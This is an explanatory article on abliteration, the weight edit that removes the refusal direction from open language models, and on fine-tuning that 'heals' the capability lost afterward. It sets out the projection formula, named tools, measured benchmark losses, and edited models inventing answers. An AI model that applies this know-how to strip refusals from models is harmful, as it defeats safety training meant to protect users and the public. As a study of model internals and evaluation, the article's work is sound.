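# Fine-tuning to repair capability loss in abliterated language models

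## What is abliteration, and what does it mean to heal a model afterwards?

Abliteration edits a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that the model stops refusing requests. The name blends "ablate" and "obliterate". Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, so anyone can download and change them. Before releasing the chat versions of these models, developers put them through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Abliteration undoes much of this without further training. Researchers have linked refusal to one direction in the model's internal activations, and abliteration removes whatever certain weight matrices contribute along that direction.

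The edit can also lower a model's scores on tasks that don't involve refusal, such as school arithmetic. Some developers then train the edited model a little further to recover what it lost, which they call healing. There are then three models to compare: the original, the edited and the healed one.

Abliteration grew out of an April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In a later comment on the post, a supervisor of the research counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

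### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own.

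Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, rather than replacing the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers on this fact. The running vector is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel through which the components exchange information. At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it.

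Because the components' writes are added together, one can calculate how much each one contributes along any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and abliteration depends on this.

### One direction for refusal

The blog post became a conference paper later that year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at the end of each instruction, and took the average for each set. The difference between the two averages at each layer is a candidate for the refusal direction. The researchers kept the candidate that worked best on separate test prompts. Scaled to length 1, it is written r̂.

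They then erased the component along r̂ from the stream at every layer and token, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they instead added the direction to the stream on harmless prompts, the models refused those too. In the blog post's example of this, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Together, the two interventions are good evidence that r̂ helps cause refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

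It is less clear what the direction represents. In the blog post, the researchers made no claim about this, saying only that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not be interpretable at all. They also did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have distinct directions, which complicates the earlier idea of a single one. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has left too vague. Adding any of these directions to the residual stream had much the same effect on behaviour, but ablation showed that several components of refusal remained. One direction is therefore enough to control most refusals in many models, but it does not contain everything a model represents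 about refusing.

### The edit

Erasing r̂ while the model runs requires extra code at every step. Abliteration gets the same result by changing the weights once. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Its output is always a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column has a component along r̂, no output can have one either. The edit is

W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and r̂r̂ᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along r̂.

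For a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and take a column (5, 5). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from the column leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Many tools let users adjust the strength of the edit. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) writes the edit as W′ = W − α r̂r̂ᵀW, where α is the strength and α = 1 gives the full removal above. With α = 0.5, the column (5, 5) becomes (2.9, 2.2) and keeps half of its component along r̂.

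The weight edit matches the run-time version exactly only if it covers every matrix that writes to the stream and nothing alters their output before it reaches the stream. Some newer models break the second condition. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 rescale each module's output, coordinate by coordinate, before adding it to the stream. Suppose the two coordinates in the example have scaling factors of 1 and 2. The edited column (0.8, −0.6) then reaches the stream as (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r̂, so the removal is incomplete.

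### How small the edit is

The worked example exaggerates how much the edit removes. Its column (5, 5) lies almost along r̂, so it loses 49 of its 50 units of squared length. In a real model, the typical loss is tiny. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that two randomly oriented directions in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/d. For d = 4,096, that is about 0.024%, which makes the removed piece about 1/64 as long as the original vector.

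The edit is repeated throughout the model so that no component can put the direction back into the stream. In Llama 3 8B, it typically applies to the matrix that produces the starting vectors and to two matrices in each of the 32 layers, for a total of 65. Repeating the edit does not increase the share removed from each matrix.

Trained weights are not random, so 0.024% is only a rough guide. Across the seven models Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of attention-head pairs were aligned much more or much less than chance would produce. A matrix that contributes heavily to refusal will lose more than 0.024%, and others will lose less.

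### Why a small edit can still cost capability

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its harm, so an edit that touches only one dimension in thousands isn't necessarily harmless. Wang also searched the weights of six models, the largest with 6.9 billion, for the two dimensions of the residual stream most critical to in-context copying, the ability to continue a sequence by repeating what followed the same token earlier in the text. Deleting them destroyed 82% to 96% of that ability. This is close to a worst case, because Wang chose the dimensions for their importance to copying, whereas developers choose r̂ for its effect on refusals.

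There are two main reasons to expect some damage from removing r̂. The first is how developers estimate it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, grammar and style as well as in harm, and the difference between their averages includes all of these. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) found that the refusal direction in a 2-billion-weight model of Alibaba's Qwen family had a cosine of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and +0.18 with one for coding. (A cosine of 0 means unrelated, and 1 or −1 means the same line.) The edit would remove a share equal to the square of the cosine, which is about 5% of the squared length of the logic direction and 3% of the coding one. These losses are modest but far above what chance would produce.

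Cristofano then subtracted such overlaps from r̂ before editing. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the standard edit and the cleaned one both reduced refusals to zero, but the KL divergence from the original, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, was 2.088 with the standard edit and 0.044 with the cleaned one. This is strong evidence that the ordinary estimate of r̂ contains unwanted material. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Cristofano's mathematics and code tests compare the original only with the cleaned edit, so they cannot show how much damage the cleaning avoided.

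Another problem with using averages, which Young mentions in a 2026 paper when reviewing earlier work, is that the direction also contains part of the harmless average. Suppose the stream's average component along r̂ is 9 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. Subtracting 7 on harmful prompts would make the two averages equal, but the edit sets both to 0, so it also changes the activations on harmless prompts.

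The other reason for damage is that the weights of later layers were trained on a stream that still had its component along r̂. Removing that component slightly changes the input to every later part whose weights respond to it. That changes the part's output, which in turn changes the input to the layers after it. Later layers sometimes partly compensate for a missing component, an effect researchers call self-repair, but Young did not measure it in the edited models, and it is hard to say how much it helps here.

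Whichever method is used, abliteration affects more than refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave original and edited versions of two models the same briefings on Polish shares and asked whether each share would go up or down over the coming week. None of the models refused any of the 21,600 decisions, yet the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Since no version could forecast the market accurately, this is a change of disposition rather than a loss of skill.

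### How developers measure the loss

Developers usually judge an edited model by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or checkable requirements. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in work on abliteration.

MMLU tests factual knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to law. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, and it measures whether the model avoids the false answer. IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In 2026, Young ran all 541 IFEval prompts under the strictest scoring, which passes a response only if it meets every requirement in the prompt.

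These tests differ in how sensitive they are to small disturbances. An MMLU answer can be a single choice among four letters, and the model often still picks the right one after its probabilities shift slightly. In GSM8K, an error at any step usually makes the final answer wrong. Young gives this explanation in the 2025 comparison for why the benchmark is so sensitive to the edit. For example, if a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it solves an eight-step problem 92% of the time. At 97% per step, it solves the problem only 78% of the time.

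### Healing

Healing an edited model means regaining the capability it lost while keeping the edit's effect on refusal. Putting the original weights back would fully restore the model's scores, but it would also restore the refusals. Developers instead try to heal the model with the ordinary methods for training chat models.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model on example answers. At each position in an example, it raises the probability the model assigns to the next token. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

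Either method can change all the weights, but many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. They freeze the existing weights and add a small trainable update to each chosen matrix, which can act along only a few directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter limited to 16 directions has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The abliteration edit is also low-rank, since it acts along only one direction in each matrix.

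In June 2024, the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne applied the idea of healing to abliterated models in his article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024). Fafuła credits the article with popularising the method under its present name. Labonne adapted code by a developer known as FailSpy, who had already published a collection of abliterated models. Labonne started with Daredevil-8B, a blend of several models built on Llama 3 8B, because it had the highest MMLU score in its size class on a public leaderboard. After abliteration, the model's scores fell on every benchmark he ran, and he proposed further training "to heal it".

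Labonne chose DPO because he thought another round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would probably break the model's performance. He described Llama 3 8B Instruct as "quite brittle" under SFT, like most models that have already been through it, and thought preference training was light enough to leave the rest of the model alone. His reasoning is plausible, but the article reports no SFT run to compare with the DPO run. He trained an adapter on a general collection of preference pairs for just under seven hours, and reported that the healed model had recovered most of the loss, though not on GSM8K.

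The recovery rate is the share of the lost score that healing restores. It equals the healed score minus the edited score, divided by the original score minus the edited score. A model that falls from 70% to 60% after the edit and rises to 68% after healing has regained 8 of the 10 points it lost, a recovery rate of 80%.

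## How much capability does the edit cost, and on which tasks?

The measured loss ranges from nothing detectable to almost 19 percentage points on GSM8K, depending on the model, the task and how the developer makes the edit. Most published changes on standard benchmarks are under two points, which is often too small to distinguish from chance. Models lose much more on some programming and specialist tasks, especially when the edit is strong.

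### Three models and three tools

Young's 2025 comparison covered four abliteration tools and 16 chat models with about 7 to 15 billion weights. Only three of the models have benchmark scores from before and after editing, and those scores cover three of the tools. Two of these tools, DECCP and ErisForge, estimate the refusal direction and apply the edit in a single pass. The third, Heretic, searches combinations of layers and edit strengths (50 in this study) for one that reduces refusals while keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original's. Young used the default settings and produced each edited model once.

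Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the comparison used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives each edited model's score minus its original model's score, in percentage points.

| Model | Tool | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | Heretic | −0.49 | −4.47 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | DECCP | −0.39 | −0.99 | +0.15 |
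| DeepSeek-7B | ErisForge | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Heretic | −0.28 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | DECCP | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | ErisForge | −0.32 | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Heretic | −1.56 | −18.81 | −1.54 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | DECCP | −0.69 | +1.51 | −0.75 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | ErisForge | −0.03 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

MMLU and HellaSwag scores never fell by more than 1.6 points. GSM8K scores fell by more than that twice, both times with Heretic. Heretic's average GSM8K change was −7.81 points, but most of this comes from Yi, and the average without Yi is −2.3.

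### Which losses are larger than chance

A benchmark score would change slightly with a different, equally good set of questions, and the standard error measures the typical size of that change. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, it is √(p(1−p)/N). The original DeepSeek model solved 44.58% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Across the models, Young reports standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and about 0.4 on the other two benchmarks, which have many more questions.

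A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.9 points on GSM8K. A change would then have to exceed about 3.7 points on GSM8K, or about 1.1 points on MMLU or HellaSwag, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Four of the 27 changes in the table pass this test: DeepSeek's GSM8K drop with Heretic and all three of Yi's drops with the same tool. Even if the edits had no effect, 27 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average. DeepSeek's drop is 2.3 standard errors from zero and could conceivably be one of them. Yi's GSM8K drop, at about 10 standard errors, is too large to be a false positive.

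This test is too strict in one respect. The original and edited models answer the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the differences question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. At that standard error, the GSM8K threshold would fall to about 2.6 points. DeepSeek's drop would look more convincing, but none of the other small GSM8K changes would become significant.

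In other respects the test is too lenient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. In the worst case, the true errors would be 2.5 times the reported ones. Yi's GSM8K drop would still be about four standard errors from zero, but DeepSeek's would be indistinguishable from noise.

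The reported errors also leave out variation between editing runs. When Young repeated ten searches in 2026 with a different random seed, the edited models' refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points, so the same tool can produce different edits of the same model. Capability may also vary between runs, but the 2025 figures come from one run each.

MMLU scores also changed little in six other models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, tested in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). The researchers removed either the refusal direction or, as a control, a random direction, and gave each model 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the random direction changed scores by at most 0.6 points, while removing the refusal direction had effects ranging from a 2.1-point drop to a 0.7-point gain. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.4 points, so even the largest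 drop is compatible with no loss.

### The 19-point drop

Heretic lowered Yi's GSM8K score from 70.89% to 52.08%, a loss of more than a quarter of its correct answers. After the other two edits, Yi scored 72.40% and 70.51%. Young suggests that the parts of a model responsible for mathematics may overlap with those responsible for refusal. This may be true of Yi, but overlap alone doesn't explain why only one of the three edits caused a large drop.

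The edits may have differed in strength. Young reports refusal rates for Heretic but not for the other two tools, so it is unclear whether those two removed as much of Yi's refusal behaviour. If they removed less, some of their apparent advantage would come from having changed the model less. Young acknowledges the problem and proposes comparing tools at matched refusal rates. Until someone does, the 19-point figure is good evidence that an edit can badly damage arithmetic, but not a reliable measure of how much damage is unavoidable when removing Yi's refusals.

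### Specialist tasks

Standard benchmarks cover only part of what people use models for. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) edited a military model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, had built from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They produced 24 versions, ranging from barely altered to very heavily edited, and tested each on ten military tasks and seven general benchmarks.

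They report relative changes, which are not comparable with the percentage points above. A relative fall of 10% takes a score from 50% to 45%, a loss of 5 points.

One fairly mild edit lowered the military scores by 2% on average. A stronger one lowered them by 4.8% on average, but the change varied widely by test. Scores fell by 16.2% on questions about maintaining the C-130 transport aircraft and rose by 0.1% on one of the combat-medicine tests. The exact size of the C-130 loss is uncertain, because the test has only 142 questions and the next weaker edit lowered the score by just 8.1%. But the loss itself is probably real, since all 11 stronger edits lowered the C-130 score by more than 10%.

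The combat-medicine score also fell, by 35.4% with the strongest edit, compared with 45.5% for aircraft maintenance. The tasks differ mainly in how much editing it takes to lower the model's score.

GSM8K, the most sensitive benchmark in Young's 2025 comparison, showed no statistically significant change in this model at any strength, even when the military average had fallen by 34%. TruthfulQA fell substantially. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested another developer's edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose GSM8K score fell by 18.2%. The effect on arithmetic therefore varies by model, and a developer who checks only GSM8K could miss most of the damage.

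The researchers could not explain the pattern. They read questions that the original model had answered correctly and a heavily edited one had not, and found no major trend. The edited model reasoned at the same length as the original but was wrong more often.

### Changed decisions with little loss of skill

Fafuła's stock-market experiment, in which edited models predicted rises more often than their originals, also included basic competence checks. Every answer had to use a valid data format, list two to four risks and name a concrete event that would reverse the prediction.

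The edited Qwen model did exactly as well as its original on these checks. The edited Gemma model did slightly worse, with 85% of its reversal events including a specific price or level, compared with 95% for the original. These checks test whether the models follow instructions, so they could not reveal a modest loss of reasoning ability, but they make it unlikely that general breakdown caused the shift towards optimism.

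Other changes were larger, and some went in opposite directions in the two models. The original Qwen model chose a one-week horizon for about 95% of its predictions, and the edited one did so for about 55%. After the edit, Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Both edited models came from the same developer, who has not fully published the procedure, so other edits may have different effects.

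These shifts matter to anyone using an edited model to make decisions, but benchmark scores don't show them. The edit didn't reduce forecasting accuracy, so further training has no loss to repair there. A developer who wanted to restore the original behaviour would have to measure the model's decisions directly.

### Newer models

The broadest recent evidence is Young's November 2026 study of ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights, in five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young made 42 edited versions of these models and tested them on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K, IFEval and two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and MBPP. In 32 of them, the edit removed one or a few directions. The other ten used Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which is not abliteration as defined here because it fits a broader change to each matrix without estimating a refusal direction.

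The edited models' average change across the five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, and about three quarters of the models finished within one point of their originals. The worst result came from ARA, while the direction-based edits ranged from −2.8 to +0.9. Young treats differences of 1 to 2 points on a single benchmark as noise.

Newer models were not consistently more or less fragile. Editing lowered OLMo 2 32B's scores by 1.1 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the method, whereas its successor Olmo 3.1 gained 0.3 to 0.6 points. In the Gemma pair, the older model stayed within 0.5 points of its original, while the newer one lost 0.5 to 2.8.

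GSM8K scores were no longer especially sensitive to the edit. Direction-based edits changed them by between −2.0 and +1.2 points. One possible reason is that the original models in this study solved 85% to 97% of the problems, compared with 45% to 71% in the 2025 comparison. A small disturbance may have less effect on a model that is already strong at school arithmetic.

The largest losses were in programming. One direction-based edit lowered Gemma 4 31B's MBPP score from 71.4% to 63.0%, and ARA lowered OLMo 2's from 44.0% to 30.8%. HumanEval changes ranged from −6.7 to +4.9 points, but that test has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that for a model scoring around 50% on HumanEval, even a paired comparison needs a difference of about 8 points to be significant. The threshold is lower for the several models here that score near 90%, but small HumanEval changes are still weak evidence of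 a real difference.

The generally small losses may understate the effect of removing refusals more completely. Young accepted only edits whose KL divergence from the original was at most 0.1, which excluded the most disruptive ones, and many of the resulting models still refused a large share of harmful prompts. However, Young also tested eight edited models published by other developers. Four of them refused less than the best of Young's own edits of the same model, and their average capability scores changed by at most one point. More extensive removal therefore need not cause large capability losses, at least on these benchmarks.

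The capability loss can be large, however. Young tested a corrected version of one editing method on four models whose output rescaling, described earlier, makes a standard edit incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the corrected edit lowered scores by 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, while GSM8K changed by less than one point. On OLMo 2, the average loss over the five benchmarks was 8.1 points.

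The KL limit did not catch this, as the corrected Gemma edit had a divergence of 0.061, well under the limit. Tools such as Heretic usually measure KL divergence on only the first token of each answer, and a model can begin an answer normally and go wrong later. Across 56 edited models, Young found essentially no correlation between this first-token measure and the change in capability (−0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation was −0.48 for a second measure, which was how much less probable the original model's complete answers had become. The second measure is more informative, but it can't replace testing the edited model on the tasks themselves.

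### How much there is to heal

Some edits cause a measurable loss for healing to repair, such as the loss in Yi's arithmetic after the Heretic edit or in Gemma 4's programming after the corrected edit. Many other edited models show no measurable loss. The recovery rate is meaningless for those models because it divides by the size of the original loss, which is tiny and uncertain.

The ErisForge edit of Yi lowered its GSM8K score from 70.89% to 70.51%, a loss of 0.38 points. Even if further training had no real effect, the next score could differ by 1.3 points, about one standard error, by chance. The recovery rate would then be 342% (1.3 / 0.38) if the score rose, or −342% if it fell.

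## Is the damage lost knowledge, changed answers or unstable output?

A benchmark score counts right answers but doesn't show why the others were wrong. An edited model might miss a question because it no longer has the necessary fact or skill, or it might still have that knowledge but choose a different answer. It might also start well, then repeat itself, become incoherent or reach the output limit before giving an answer.

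These problems should respond differently to further training. A model that has lost a fact has to learn it again, so training should restore the facts in the training examples and few others. A model whose answers have changed still has its facts, so a small amount of training on how to answer should also help with questions it never saw in training. Unstable output should improve with examples of complete, well-organised answers on almost any subject. The score would then rise because the model finishes more of its answers, while the accuracy of its finished answers would change little. A higher limit on answer length might recover some of the lost score without any training.

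Most edits barely change MMLU scores, which suggests that they don't erase knowledge on a large scale. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a finer measure, the probability a model gives to the correct letter, which can fall without changing the model's answer. The questions came from WMDP, a test of potentially dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction left that probability essentially unchanged, although it made refusals less likely when the researchers asked for open-ended answers.

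Models might still lose specialised knowledge. After FitzGerald and colleagues edited a military model, it did much worse on aircraft maintenance. Its reasoning was as long as before, so answers breaking off early probably didn't cause the drop. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact or still has it and no longer selects it.

### Testing for truth inside the model

A 2026 forum post tried to separate lost knowledge from changed answers in Qwen3.5-27B. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models. That rule concerns the writing, not the data, but the results come from a single author who edited each model only once.

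The author used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations on true statements, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal", and false ones, such as "Lisbon is in Spain", then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. If the boundary also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about which statements are true.

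For each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, the author checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a true answer or a false one. The usual multiple-choice version has more options, but several of the wrong ones mean nearly the same thing, so a solver can often find the right answer without reading the question.

After the edit, the probe's accuracy barely changed, going from 87.3% to 86.7%. The share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%, which is too large a change to put down to chance. If the edit had erased what the model knew, both figures should have fallen. (A share near 50% is unremarkable here, since every TruthfulQA question has a tempting false answer.)

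The margin for each question is the average log-probability per token of the true answer minus that of the false one, and the change in margin measures how far the preference moved. In Qwen, the average margin fell by 0.113, so the true answer's per-token probability fell by about 11% relative to the false answer's. Differences in length, word frequency and fluency between the answers explained at most 3% of the variation from question to question.

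In these models, the margins moved towards the false answer by a roughly constant amount. That doesn't look like added noise either, which would weaken strong preferences for both true and false answers and pull the margins towards zero. At least on TruthfulQA, the damage is better described as changed answers than as unstable output.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern as Qwen in a milder form, while Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma 2 9B did not show it. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up test in which three of the models wrote their own answers.

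| Model | Change in average margin | Written answers with a falsehood, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.113 | 18.6% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.082 | 42.2% → 47.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.016 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.015 | 31.5% → 30.8% |

Size can't explain why only some of the models were affected, since the affected Llama model is about as large as the two unaffected ones. The four models also differ in their training and design, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

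The usual check on an edit, KL divergence on harmless prompts, would have missed the change. The edited Qwen model's divergence was 0.034, well under the limit of 0.1 that Young used in 2026. Those prompts did not include the TruthfulQA questions, but the divergence could be small even on such questions. If a model is choosing between two answers and its probability for the true one falls from 55% to 45%, its choice reverses, but the KL divergence is only 0.02.

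### How much the probe can show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers still use it as they did before the edit. If the edit made the information harder for those layers to use, the probe could succeed while the model's answers got worse. Healing would then have to restore the model's access to information it still contains.

A probe can also predict well by picking up clues in the question's wording instead of detecting what the model knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicting whether the model would answer correctly beat the best of these classifiers by at most about 3 points, which was within the noise. Most of the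 probe's accuracy could therefore be achieved using the question alone.

If the truth probe relied on similar clues, its accuracy would have stayed near 87% whatever the edit did to the model's knowledge. TruthfulQA does contain such clues. In the usual multiple-choice version, always choosing the shortest answer gets about 65% right, according to an analysis by Alex Turner. The probe result is therefore good evidence against a wholesale loss of knowledge but weaker evidence against a small one.

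### Invented answers

In the forum post, the effect on Qwen was much larger when the models could write freely. After the edit, 115 of Qwen's answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way. Gemma 2, chosen in advance as the control because its preferences had not changed, showed no increase in false answers.

Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen model answered that it has no recorded composer, but the edited model confidently named one.

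Language models graded these answers, and they agreed only moderately with human graders (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Grading errors matter more for the absolute rates than for the comparison between the two models, unless the graders treated the models' writing styles differently. If the edited model makes more claims per answer, it would also have more chances to say something false, even if each claim were as reliable as before.

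Kazei's experiments independently support the idea that a model can lose restraint while keeping its knowledge. They concern a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147.

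When Kazei pushed the model's activations away from refusal, most refusals turned into invented answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The push changed whether the model attempted an answer, but apparently not what it knew. Safety refusals and refusals from ignorance have distinct directions, so this is an analogy to abliteration, not a test of it. But it resembles the nursery-rhyme example, where the right response was to say that no answer exists.

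Healing would then partly involve teaching the model when to withhold an answer. Training on fluent, correct answers might not be enough, because the original model did better on such questions by declining to give a name.

### TruthfulQA losses in other work

The TruthfulQA loss is better established than its explanation. Arditi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which their edited models consistently did worse, with drops of 1.4 points in Qwen 72B, 2.3 in Llama 3 70B, 2.4 in Gemma 7B and 3.5 in Yi 34B. A 2026 preprint by Kabir and Tiganj reports drops of 2.7 points for a Qwen model and 4.2 for a Llama model. Another preprint, by Nanfack and colleagues, reports a drop of 2.2 points for Llama 2 13B.

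TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so its standard error is more than 1.5 points, and several of these drops would be unconvincing alone. They are more convincing together because all seven models got worse, whereas some should have improved if the edits had no effect.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) also reports the loss, including a drop of 8.3 points in Gemma 2 9B, the model in which the forum author found no change. The two measurements used different scoring, and Wollschläger and colleagues used the multiple-choice version that rewards guessing from the options. It is doubtful that Gemma avoids the loss until someone scores the same edited model both ways.

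These scores alone don't show whether a model has lost the correct answer or still has it but has become more likely to repeat a myth. The probe experiment is the only attempt to tell these apart, and it covers four models.

### Answers that never finish

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to cause problems. Abliterlitics, an open-source project that compares edited models with their originals, tested ten edited versions of one such model from Google. Its comparison, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, reports the usual GSM8K score, the share of questions on which the model never finished reasoning, and the accuracy on the rest.

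The table shows the original and four of the ten edited versions. The last two columns are changes from the original, in percentage points.

| Version | GSM8K, all questions | Unfinished answers | GSM8K, finished answers | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Standard edit, 6 layers | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% | −14.3 | −5.6 |
| Norm-preserving edit, 33 layers | 81.3% | 8.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 | −2.0 |
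| Null-space edit, 48 layers | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% | −5.1 | −4.9 |
| Undisclosed method, 48 layers | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% | −17.2 | −22.4 |

(A null-space edit tries to confine the change to directions that ordinary inputs barely use. A later part of this section explains norm preservation.)

After the standard edit, the model's arithmetic score fell by 15.1 points, mostly because it finished fewer answers. The score over all questions is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. For the original, that is 92.4% × 88.7% = 82.0%. For the edited model, it is 76.0% × 88.0% = 66.9%. If the edited model had matched the original's accuracy on the answers it finished, it would have scored 67.4%. The unfinished answers therefore account for about 14.6 points of the fall, and lower accuracy for the other 0.5.

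Abliterlitics concludes that the gap consists entirely of reasoning loops and that the model's mathematics is intact. The figures don't establish this, because the two accuracies come from different sets of questions. The original model finished 1,219 of the 1,319 questions, and the edited model finished 1,002. If the additional 217 unfinished questions were harder than average, the edited model's 88.0% accuracy comes from an easier set.

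If the original solved 75% of those 217 questions, or 163 of them, it must have solved 918 of the remaining 1,002 (91.6%), because it solved 1,081 overall. The edited model would then be 3.6 points worse on the same questions, instead of 0.7. In the worst case, all 138 of the original's wrong answers would be among the 217, and the real gap would be 12 points. In the best case, the original would have solved all 217, and the edited model would be slightly better on the rest. These figures assume that the edited model also failed to finish every question that the original left unfinished. Comparing the models only on questions that both finished would remove much of the uncertainty.

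The other tests give some reason to suspect a hidden loss. Abliterlitics scored MMLU-Pro from the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the model reason first, so loops could not have lowered those scores. Yet the version with the undisclosed method lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, even though it apparently got 86.0% of its finished GSM8K answers right. Its arithmetic may have survived unusually well, or it may have finished mainly the easy problems. The standard edit also lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 5.6 points, so instability was not its only effect.

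Even so, unfinished answers caused much of the fall in GSM8K scores. Six of the ten edited versions left 6.9% to 8.6% of answers unfinished, about the same as the original, and their overall scores changed by no more than 1.4 points. The other four left 19.6% to 38.2% unfinished and lost 10.5 to 28.8 points.

The rate of unfinished answers also depends on the test setup. In Abliterlitics' first attempt, 92% of responses were empty. The worked examples in the prompt had sent the model into loops, and a rule for detecting the end of an answer had cut off its reasoning. Removing the examples and the rule fixed the problem without changing the model's weights. A developer who sees a large GSM8K loss should therefore rule out such causes before training the model to repair its arithmetic.

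Young's 2026 study, which turned reasoning off, fits this account. The direction-based edits in its main comparison changed the GSM8K score of the larger Gemma 4 31B by at most 0.4 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in size and in the edits applied to them.

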